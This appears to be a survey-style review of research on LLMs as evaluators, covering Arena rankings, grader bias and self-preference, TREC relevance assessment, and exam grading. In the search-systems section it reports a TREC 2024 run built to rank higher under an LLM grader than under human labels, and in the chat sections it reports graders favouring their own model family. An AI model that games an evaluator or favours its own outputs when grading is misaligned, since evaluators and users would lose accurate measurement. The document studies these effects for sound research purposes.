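Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how using a single comparison model affects the ranking. They had five LLM graders compare every pair of 22 systems on Arena-Hard 2.0, then recalculated the ranking with each system in turn as the only comparison model. The table shows tau for each grader. The first two columns are averages over the 22 possible comparison models.

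| LLM grader | One comparison model against the grader's own full ranking | One comparison model against the Arena ranking | Full ranking against the Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.901 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.884 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.873 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.902 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.904 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

With Qwen3 235B, for example, the ranking based on a single comparison model agrees with the grader's full ranking at a tau of about 0.90, but with the voters' ranking at only about 0.42. The 0.90 measures consistency. A grader that overrates a system will probably do so in both rankings, so the error won't lower their agreement. The last column shows that running all the comparisons hardly brings the grader closer to the voters, so on average the use of a single comparison model explains very little of the disagreement.

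These values are much lower than the 0.83 in *JuStRank*, but the newer graders aren't necessarily worse. The 22 systems were all fairly recent, so they probably differed less in quality. Gera and colleagues also used only votes on difficult English prompts, to match the prompts they gave the graders, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the Arena's general ranking.

The average also hides large differences between comparison models. The worst choice for all five graders was o3, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked strongest in the set. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, using o3 gave a tau of 0.818 with the full ranking and 0.324 with the Arena ranking. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked system, gave taus of 0.957 and 0.514. Very weak comparison models also gave poor agreement.

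The reason is that a prompt helps separate two systems only if they get different verdicts against the comparison model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other system, so those prompts were little help in comparing the others. On average, two systems got different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the comparison model and on 61% with o3-mini, the most informative choice.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues worked out what this means for close systems. Suppose that, on the prompts where two systems get different verdicts, the better one wins 55% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting its lead at the usual 5% significance level requires 617 such prompts. The total needed is

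617 / 0.61 ≈ 1,012 prompts with o3-mini

617 / 0.45 ≈ 1,372 prompts with o3

Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts. A test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 for an average comparison model, which is still more than the benchmark has.

Comparing every system with one strong model can produce a poor ranking even when people do the grading. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 Arena votes on 64 systems and scored each system only by its contests against one fixed opponent. Tau with the official Arena ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on the opponent, and it was lowest with the GPT-4 Turbo version that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. That model had more votes than any of the other nine opponents, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the low value.

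WildBench averages the results from three comparison models of different strengths. This gives a tau of 0.90, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for each model alone, but it uses three times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues mixed comparison models on AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons, and no mixture was consistently better than a single model. For pairs within two points of each other, tau stayed below 0.1 with every mixture.

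## A change of grader: five LLM graders on the same votes

On the leaderboards, LLM graders and Arena voters usually saw different prompts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim had five current LLM graders judge the same pairs of answers that visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on. The rankings still depended heavily on the grader. Kendall's tau between a grader's ranking and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

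### The test and its result

Han and Kim used 4,000 Arena comparisons from 2025, each with one visitor's vote. The sample contains no tied votes. The examinees were nine systems, which met in 33 of the 36 possible pairs.

The graders were three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Opus and Sonnet are larger models, and the other three are cheap. Each grader saw every pair of answers in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the verdict counted as a tie. The Bradley–Terry model then turned the votes and each grader's verdicts into rankings.

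| LLM grader | Ties | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Swapped pairs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 0.302 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 0.266 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 0.217 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 0.202 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 0.052 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 15 |

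Han and Kim registered their predictions before requesting these verdicts. They expected graders to disagree with voters on single comparisons (median kappa below 0.6) but to rank the systems similarly (median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was low, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the prediction failed.

The registered plan included a sixth grader, a model with downloadable weights. Han and Kim dropped it after seeing the Anthropic models' results, because they did not open another hosting account. Dropping it can't have caused the failure, because the median tau of the six would have been 0.78 even if the sixth grader had matched the voters' ranking perfectly.

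The kappa values look worse than they are. No vote was a tie, so every tie by a grader counts as a disagreement. If voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, Flash-Lite's kappa of 0.30 means that it sided with the voter about 70% of the time when it picked a winner. For Luna the figure is about 54%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar contrast when they tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between chatbots' answers. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51.

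### Why the closest match to voters may not be the best grader

Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with Arena voters more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did, both on single comparisons and on the ranking. But voters can favor style over accuracy. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, though they can't test this with their data.

Users and LLM graders seem to judge data analysis by different criteria. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three LLM graders judged 500 pairs of reports that users had already voted on. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the graders did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The graders' explanations put more emphasis on validation and statistical support.

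Norman and colleagues' results also show that a grader's agreement with preferences is a poor guide to whether it can recognize a correct answer. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.6's 0.49. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama's kappa was 0.28 and Opus's was 0.88.

Luna's poor result may not reflect its full ability either, because it ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning.

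### Random errors can produce the same values of tau

A low tau might mean that a grader is biased towards certain systems, or only that it makes many random errors. Han and Kim simulated the second possibility by keeping each grader's share of ties and its rate of agreement with voters, but assigning the disagreements at random. All five observed values of tau fell within the range that contained 95% of the simulated ones.

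A rough calculation shows how random errors could do so much damage. Let t be a grader's share of ties and a the share of its other verdicts that match the vote. If the errors are random, the grader shrinks the difference between two systems' win rates by a factor of

(1 − t)(2a − 1)

This is about 0.35 for Flash-Lite, 0.23 for Opus and 0.06 for Luna. A lead of 10 percentage points among voters therefore shrinks to 3.5 points with Flash-Lite, 2.3 with Opus and 0.6 with Luna. Each system took part in about 890 comparisons, so the difference between two systems has a random error of roughly 2 points. The chance that the two systems swap places is then about 4% with Flash-Lite, 15% with Opus and 38% with Luna.

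With only nine systems, tau varies too much by chance for the simulation to show whether the errors were random or biased.

The nine systems' closeness in quality also matters. The votes clearly favoured one system in only 23 of the 33 pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that disagreements about close pairs usually do little harm to a ranking, while disagreements about distant pairs do much more. In their simulation, every grader picked the human's choice 60% of the time, but agreement with the true ranking fell sharply as more of the errors involved distant pairs.

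They found a similar pattern when real models ranked school texts and student essays. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs of school texts when the order within the pair was reversed, yet its ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4 nano changed its verdict on only 22% of pairs, but its rho was barely higher, at 0.69. However, those texts varied widely in difficulty, so they were easier to rank than nine similar systems.

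### Errors by company

Grouping the errors by the company that made each examinee reveals bias. The next table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each grader scored a company's systems than the voters did.

| LLM grader | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
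| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Random errors pull every score towards 50%, so they raise the scores of the systems voters liked least and lower those of the systems they liked most. Voters ranked the three Anthropic systems last, but Haiku and Flash-Lite scored them even lower than voters did. Google's systems came first and fourth with voters, but four of the five graders scored them even higher. The systems from Alibaba and Mistral came fifth and sixth, where random errors should have made little difference, but all five graders scored them lower than voters did.

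These biases can move a system several places in the ranking. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth.

Han and Kim also compared each grader's error on its own company's systems with its average error on the other companies' systems. The difference was +17.3 points for Opus, +12.9 for Sonnet and +19.3 for Flash-Lite. These differences do not by themselves show that graders favor their own companies, because the same calculation gives Haiku, an Anthropic model, a 15.2-point preference for Google. Most of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google is therefore not due to Google having made it. Luna, from OpenAI, raised Anthropic's systems more than any Anthropic grader did.

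### Measuring self-preference

A better test compares different graders' verdicts on the same examinee. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model graded its own answers, so the test measured whether graders favored other models from their own family.

Qwen graders gave Qwen's answers an average score of 62.0%, counting a win as 100% and a tie as 50%. The other families' graders gave them 54.4%, so Qwen graders favoured Qwen by 7.6 points. Qwen graders gave the other families' answers 46.0%, but that 16-point gap overstates their preference because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

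Yi graders gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while graders from the other families gave them only 42.1%, so the Yi graders' preference was also 7.6 points. The simpler calculation missed this preference because it compared the 49.7% with the 50.1% that Yi graders gave other answers. All four families preferred their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiar wording may explain part of this. On average, a grader assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in its own family's answers as in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't prove familiarity was the cause, because a model may both predict good answers more easily and rate them higher.

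Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether models favour their own answers. Eight models from four companies answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average. Gera and colleagues had found self-preference in only some of their graders. The same comparison would have helped show whether GPT-4V favoured its own answers in *SciEx*, where it ranked itself above Claude when it had no reference answers.

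Hiding the authors' names does not remedy self-preference, which fell slightly, by 0.09 positions, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names. They had no physicians' rankings for comparison, so the 1.22 positions measure the distance from other LLMs' rankings, not from experts'.

### Checking one grader with another

People who have no human grades often repeat a comparison with a second LLM from another company. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs in which the votes clearly favoured one system. A grader reached a conclusion about a pair if its verdicts clearly favoured one system, and two graders reached a joint conclusion if both clearly favoured the same system.

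| Grader or graders | Conclusions (of 23 pairs) | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

The share of conclusions that matched the voters averaged 80% for the three graders alone and 90% for the three combinations. The whole gain came from screening out Luna's errors. Seven of Luna's 14 conclusions were wrong, and a second grader blocked six of those seven, but only 8 of the 23 pairs (35%) still had a conclusion. Replacing Luna with Haiku would have given 22 correct conclusions instead of 7.

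Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite did not reveal their error, since both were wrong about the same pair. Agreement between two graders therefore does not guarantee that voters would agree with them. Frequent disagreement is a sign that at least one grader is unreliable, but finding out which one requires some human grades.

### When more verdicts don't help

Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a grader needs to identify the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time. They drew repeated samples of 25 to 100 comparisons from each of 23 pairs in which voters preferred one system by at least 60% to 40%. For 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from either Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough, while eight pairs required 50 or more votes. A grader that shares the majority's preference can be more consistent than the voters, whose individual tastes vary.

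Among the other graders, Sonnet never reached the 95% mark on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. More verdicts bring the result closer to the grader's own preference, which may not be the voters'. If voters prefer system X to system Y 60% of the time but the grader prefers X only 48% of the time, extra verdicts will only make the grader's preference for Y clearer. If the grader prefers X 52% of the time, extra verdicts help, but it takes about 1,700 verdicts to put X ahead with 95% reliability.

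### Errors that a whole panel shares

A panel of several LLM graders works best if its members make different mistakes. In Han and Kim's data, the three cheap graders all picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

This may reflect the voters more than the graders. Each comparison has only one vote, and if the visitor who cast it had an unusual preference, three good graders would all disagree with the vote. A September 2026 analysis by the Arena Team, which Han and Kim summarize, has the same limitation. Twelve LLM graders judged 1,460 comparisons, and even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

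Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a more reliable reference, with 100 human labels for each item. In the main test, nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent graders the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of graders could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

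The nine-grader panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing graders from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs of graders with the most similar errors were all from different companies. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, which is closer to the Arena's task, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and did worse than its best member.

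Kohli didn't test rankings. Shared errors change a ranking only if they favour some examinees over others. Han and Kim's five graders shared errors of this kind, as all of them marked down the systems from Mistral and Alibaba. The ranking from the five graders' majority vote had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, below the 0.89 that Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached alone.

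## Search systems: rankings under different relevance assessors

In the 1990s, Ellen Voorhees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that people often disagree about which documents answer a query, but that replacing one person's labels with another's hardly changes the ranking of search systems. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged about 0.94. An LLM grader has since produced a ranking with a tau of 0.89 against that of human assessors. But the two rankings agree much less on the order of the best systems, and a search system can rank higher by using the same kind of model as the grader.

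### How search systems are scored

Comparing search systems requires a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance labels, which record how well a document answers a query. The search systems are the examinees, and the labels are the individual grades. NIST runs the best-known tests, at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each query. Nobody can read millions of documents, so the organizers pool the top results from all the systems, and a human assessor labels only those. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

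Several measures turn the labels into a score for each query, and a system's final score is the average over all queries:

- Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant.
- Recall at 10 is the share of all known relevant documents that appear in the first ten results.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result.
- nDCG at 10 gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for documents near the top.

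In its simplest form, nDCG starts from the sum

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i. A document with a grade of 3 adds 3 points in first place, 1.5 in third and about 0.9 in tenth. Dividing the sum by the highest one possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1.

Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that these scores mean little in absolute terms, because they change with the assessor and the collection. Only comparisons between systems on the same collection are meaningful, so disagreement between assessors matters only if it changes those comparisons.

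### Replacing one human assessor with another

Voorhees (1998) tested whether the ranking of search systems changes when different assessors judge relevance, and published a fuller account in 2000 as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. The test used 48 queries from TREC-4, the fourth Text Retrieval Conference. For each query, two more assessors relabelled a sample of the documents the original assessor had labelled. NIST used 14 assessors in all.

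Voorhees measured agreement between two assessors by overlap, the number of documents that both call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. The overlap was only 0.42 to 0.49. For example, if two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and 65 are the same, the overlap is 65/135, or 0.48. This much disagreement limits how well a search system can score. NIST cites Voorhees's estimate that the ceiling is 65% precision at 65% recall, which is what the second assessor in the example would score against the first one's labels.

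Each of the 48 queries had three sets of labels, so there were about 8 × 10²² ways to choose one set per query. Voorhees ranked the systems under many of these combinations and compared the rankings. NIST gives the mean tau as 0.938, which means that two rankings put about 97% of system pairs in the same order on average. The result was similar with other queries, measures and groups of assessors. In a later test on question answering, NIST found a mean tau of 0.963 between rankings that each relied on one person's judgements.

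The rankings are stable partly because assessors disagree mostly about borderline documents. A strict assessor rejects many of these, which mostly lowers all the systems' scores without changing their order. One assessor's preferences may favour some systems on a single query, but the next query has a different assessor, and over 48 queries these effects partly cancel. An LLM grader labels every query itself, so any preference for one kind of system can add up across queries.

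In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's test to see whether the result would hold for modern collections, which have shorter documents, finer grades and no written description of what the searcher wants. They used 43 queries from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with eight search researchers as the new assessors. Assessors could interpret the same query very differently. For "dog day afternoon meaning", they had to decide whether the searcher meant the phrase or the film.

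When Parry and colleagues reduced the four relevance grades to relevant or irrelevant, the overlap among the original and new assessors was 0.45 to 0.48, similar to the overlap in TREC-4. With all four grades, the overlap was only 0.11 to 0.19. Even so, the tau correlation with the original ranking of search systems averaged 0.879 when systems were ranked using the new assessors' labels and 0.897 when they were ranked using mixtures of new and original labels.

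The systems that changed rank most use an LLM to rank documents or learned from a system that does. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. If so, systems can adapt to a human grader's labels as well as to an LLM's.

### The 0.9 convention

These results led to a rule of thumb that two rankings are equivalent for practical purposes if their tau is at least 0.9, and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. The reasoning is that a new labelling method does no harm if it changes the ranking no more than a new human assessor would. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) attribute this convention to Voorhees and follow it, but note that no strict rule exists.

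A fixed threshold of 0.9 has weaknesses as a standard, partly because the human averages above range from 0.88 to 0.96. Tau also rises when the systems vary widely in quality, as on the chat leaderboards. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) raises the same concern about search systems.

The 0.9 threshold for tau also does not limit where in the ranking the swaps fall. Seventy-five systems form 2,775 pairs, and tau is still 0.9 when 138 of them are swapped. The top 20 systems form only 190 pairs. If all 138 swaps were among those, tau for the top 20 would be −0.45, and the overall tau would still meet the threshold.

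### UMBRELA and the best systems at TREC 2024

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM and human labels from TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. It covered only the search step. Participants submitted 77 runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries), with up to 100 passages for each of 301 queries. NIST's assessors fully labelled 27 of the queries. The LLM grader, UMBRELA, grades each passage from 0 to 3. It is an open-source version of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing.

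Tau between the LLM's ranking and the assessors' was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried having UMBRELA filter the passages before people labelled them, and having people correct UMBRELA's labels. Neither procedure produced a ranking closer to the fully human one than UMBRELA alone did. They concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace human labels for measuring how well a run performs.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. They took 75 of the systems and recalculated tau for those that the human assessors had ranked highest. It was about 0.85 for the top 60, but 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. The system that the LLM ranked first was fifth in the assessors' ranking, and the assessors' top system was sixth in the LLM's. Comparisons among the top systems matter most because researchers usually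 have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

A tau of 0.51 means that about 46 of the 190 pairs among the top 20 systems were swapped. Roughly 150 of all 2,775 pairs were swapped, so the top 20 account for 7% of the pairs but about 30% of the swaps.

Some of this drop would occur with any grader, because the best systems have similar scores. Testing whether UMBRELA did worse than a human assessor requires a second set of human labels for the same systems, which Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge they did not have. Their 0.89 can only be compared with human figures from other collections, such as the 0.88 to 0.90 in the study by Parry and colleagues. The objection also lacks a comparison between human assessors, and two people might also agree poorly about the top 20. Clarke and Dietz themselves accept that, with only 27 queries, statistical noise could explain some of the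 differences.

Parry and colleagues' results suggest that human labels have trouble separating the best systems too. They ranked documents by their new assessors' combined grades and scored that ranking under the original labels, as if a search system had produced it. It reached an nDCG of 0.81, while the best real systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be matching the original assessors' opinions more closely than other people do.

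The defenders' strongest arguments are practical. The TREC 2024 queries were new, so the LLM could not have learned the labels in training, which Clarke and Dietz count in the study's favour. Human labels are also expensive, and hired labellers are not always good at the work. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft has used LLMs alongside expert assessors for Bing since late 2022, and found that the LLMs could label much better than outside contractors. Microsoft still checks the LLM's labels regularly against those of trained assessors.

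### Four auditors and six LLM graders

NormasTCU, a collection by Fernandes and colleagues, contains 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts and 46 queries. Four of the court's auditors independently labelled 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2), though each left some pairs unjudged. The reference label for each pair was the rounded average of the auditors' labels. Three LLMs (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4) labelled the same pairs twice, once with a prompt for only a label and once with a prompt for a short reason followed by a label.

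The LLMs were lenient. GPT-5 mini labelled only about 215 pairs as irrelevant, compared with 513 in the reference labels. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors but only 0.32 to 0.53 between an LLM and an auditor.

The next table shows tau with the reference ranking of 15 search systems.

| Grader | Unjudged pairs | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
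|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Auditor 2 | 99 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Auditor 3 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Auditor 4 | 87 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Six LLM graders (range) | 0 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.94 |

On precision at 10, all six LLM graders fell short of the conventional 0.9 threshold, but so did three of the four auditors. Under Auditor 2's labels, the system ranked third in the reference ranking dropped to ninth.

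That drop reflects a small difference in the number of relevant documents found. Under the reference labels, the third-placed system found 86 relevant documents among its 460 top-ten results (ten per query), and the ninth-placed system found 76. Fernandes and colleagues think that the missing labels contributed to Auditor 2's low agreement. The missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because Auditor 4 left almost as many pairs unjudged and still reached 0.86 on this measure.

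The fairest human comparison is with Auditors 1 and 3, who judged nearly everything. The LLM graders did somewhat worse than these two on precision and recall, but four of the six did better than both on mean reciprocal rank, with a tau of 0.94. The auditors had an advantage because their own labels went into the reference. A good LLM grader can therefore rank these systems about as well as one careful auditor, at least on the measures that take position into account. But eight of the 15 systems are variants of the same keyword-matching method, and most of the confidence intervals for the LLM graders extend below 0.9.

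Sabiazinho with the reasoning prompt ranked the systems closer to the reference than DeepSeek with the simple prompt on all four measures, even though its labels were further from the auditors'. On nDCG, its tau was 0.92, against 0.81 for DeepSeek. Sabiazinho had the highest mean absolute error, 0.66 on the scale from 0 to 2, and DeepSeek had the lowest, 0.46. Sabiazinho was very lenient, but evidently its leniency was more uniform across the 15 systems.

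### When a system uses its own grader

Ranking documents and grading them are almost the same task, because both require estimating how well a document answers a query. A developer can therefore use an LLM grader in a search system as a re-ranker, which re-sorts the initial results by the grades it predicts. If the same LLM then grades the system, the evaluation is circular.

Suppose a human assessor and an LLM each judge ten documents relevant to a query, but only seven are on both lists. System X returns the LLM's ten documents first, so its precision is 100% by the LLM's judgments and 70% by the assessor's. System Y's top ten contains six of the seven shared documents, two that only the assessor accepts and two that neither accepts, so its precision is 80% by the assessor's judgments and 60% by the LLM's. Y is better for the human reader, but the LLM scores X 40 points higher. X gains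 because it makes the same mistakes as its grader. This differs from self-preference in chat graders, which concerns answers that a model has written, because the search system writes nothing.

A team at TREC 2024 designed a run to rank higher under UMBRELA's labels than under human ones. The team pooled results from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the human ones. The team did not use UMBRELA's own prompt, so keeping a grader's prompt secret may do little to prevent this.

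Tau can stay high even when one system's rank changes a lot. If one system among 75 rises 23 places and the others keep their order, 23 of the 2,775 pairs are swapped and tau is still 0.98.

Re-ranking with an LLM often improves the results, so it is not cheating in itself. When the same team re-ranked the track's baseline run with an LLM, the run rose from ninth to fourth place under human labels and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's. But UMBRELA's score alone isn't enough to distinguish a real improvement from a mistake that the re-ranker and UMBRELA share.

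Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every submitted run were re-ranked by UMBRELA's labels. They scored the re-ranked runs with the same labels and compared the resulting ranking of runs with the one based on human labels.

| Systems included | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
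| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The last figure, though the most striking, is the least informative, because five systems form only ten pairs and a random order would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about 24% of the time. Among the top 20 and the top 15, re-ranking lowered tau by only 0.07, so most of the disagreement there existed without re-ranking. The larger fall, for the top 60, also has a cause unrelated to any fault in the grader, since giving every system the same final step makes the systems more alike.

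The scores themselves are better evidence of circularity. After UMBRELA re-ranked their passages, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under its labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. Once UMBRELA has sorted a system's passages, the system can lose points under UMBRELA's labels only for failing to find good passages, so UMBRELA's score no longer measures how well the passages are ordered for a human reader.

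Balog and colleagues found a related bias without such a simulation. On data from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, LLM graders significantly favoured systems that use an LLM to rank documents. The graders also had difficulty detecting small differences between systems that were statistically significant under human labels.

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026), a summary of later work by Dietz, describes how the problem could spread unnoticed. Researchers first confirm that an LLM grader agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then find that the grader's signal improves their systems and adopt it widely. The original check no longer applies, because it covered systems that did not share the grader's mistakes. However, the leaderboard looks as sound as before.

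Dietz argues that the usual safeguards, such as panels of graders, varied prompts and models from different companies, offer no lasting protection because developers can build them into their own systems. Only human judgement of new results can't be built in this way, so each round of evaluation needs fresh human labels.

### Checking the top of the ranking

Dietz also helped develop a resource for such repeated checks. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) tested it on three 2025 TREC tracks, in which systems search for documents and then write an answer with citations. For DRAGUN, the systems write reports that help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy, while for RAG and RAGTIME they write longer answers to a query.

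Besides tau, Farzi and colleagues report a version that gives more weight to the top of the ranking:

τ(AP) = 2/(n − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

The sum runs from the second system in the LLM's ranking to the last. For the system at position i, C(i) is the number of systems above it in the LLM's ranking that are also above it in the reference ranking. If two adjacent systems out of five change places, ordinary tau is 0.8 wherever the swap occurs. The top-weighted version is 0.5 if the swap is between the first two systems and 0.875 if it is between the last two.

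The table compares two LLM graders with a simple formula that scores an answer by its length and the words it shares with the query. For RAGTIME, the table uses the official score, which measures how much of the required information an answer covers.

| Grader | DRAGUN: tau | DRAGUN: top-weighted | RAG: tau | RAG: top-weighted | RAGTIME: tau | RAGTIME: top-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
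| Word-and-length formula | 0.531 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.080 | 0.382 | 0.150 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.336 | 0.486 | 0.212 | 0.691 | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.362 | 0.507 | 0.333 | 0.673 | 0.439 |

The top-weighted figure is lower in every case. On DRAGUN, the formula has the highest tau, but both LLMs are better at the top of the ranking. Both LLMs are fairly old, and newer ones might do better.

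The highest agreement in the table, on RAGTIME, shows mainly that one LLM ranks the systems much as another does, because RAGTIME's official scores came from an automatic method that uses Llama 3.3 70B. By tau, Llama 3.1 matched the official ranking slightly better than Qwen did, though Qwen did better on the other two tracks. Farzi and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the two Llama models belong to the same family. But the difference is small, and by Pearson's r Qwen was ahead on RAGTIME too, at 0.953 to 0.935.

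## Human students: when one place in the order matters

Students are harder to rank than the AI systems in the earlier cases because many students have nearly equal scores. The lecturers' averages for the seven language models in *SciEx* were 6.3 percentage points apart on average. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) studied a university exam on which 28 students' totals spanned only about 30 points, so neighbours in the ranking were about 1.1 points apart on average.

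Students also answer far fewer questions than models do: the mathematics students answered seven, and the *SciEx* models answered 154. If a grader's random errors are independent and equally large in both cases, the error in a student's average is about 4.7 times the error in a model's (√(154/7)).

Ranking two students in the wrong order can change who gets a prize or a university place, while the same error seldom harms anyone when the examinees are chatbots. Whether a particular grading error matters depends on how the school uses the marks.

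### Ranking students and passing them

When a university offers ten places to the ten best candidates, it makes a relative decision, which depends only on how students compare with one another. An absolute decision depends on whether each student meets a fixed standard, such as a pass mark.

Suppose an expert gives Ana 50 and Ben 49. The table shows who would get the last university place if only these two were competing for it, and who would pass if the pass mark were 50.

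| Grading | Ana | Ben | Gets the last place | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 49 | Ana | Ana |
| One LLM, 4 points too harsh on both | 46 | 45 | Ana | Nobody |
| One LLM, 4 points too generous to both | 54 | 53 | Ana | Both |
| One LLM, 1 point too harsh on Ana and 1 too generous to Ben | 49 | 50 | Ben | Ben |
| Two LLMs, Ana's 4 points too harsh and Ben's accurate | 46 | 49 | Ben | Nobody |

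If one grader is equally severe with every student, the ranking doesn't change. But severity causes wrong decisions at a fixed pass mark, and it distorts the ranking when different graders mark different students. The LLM that was off by one point on each student distorted the ranking more than the LLMs that were off by four points.

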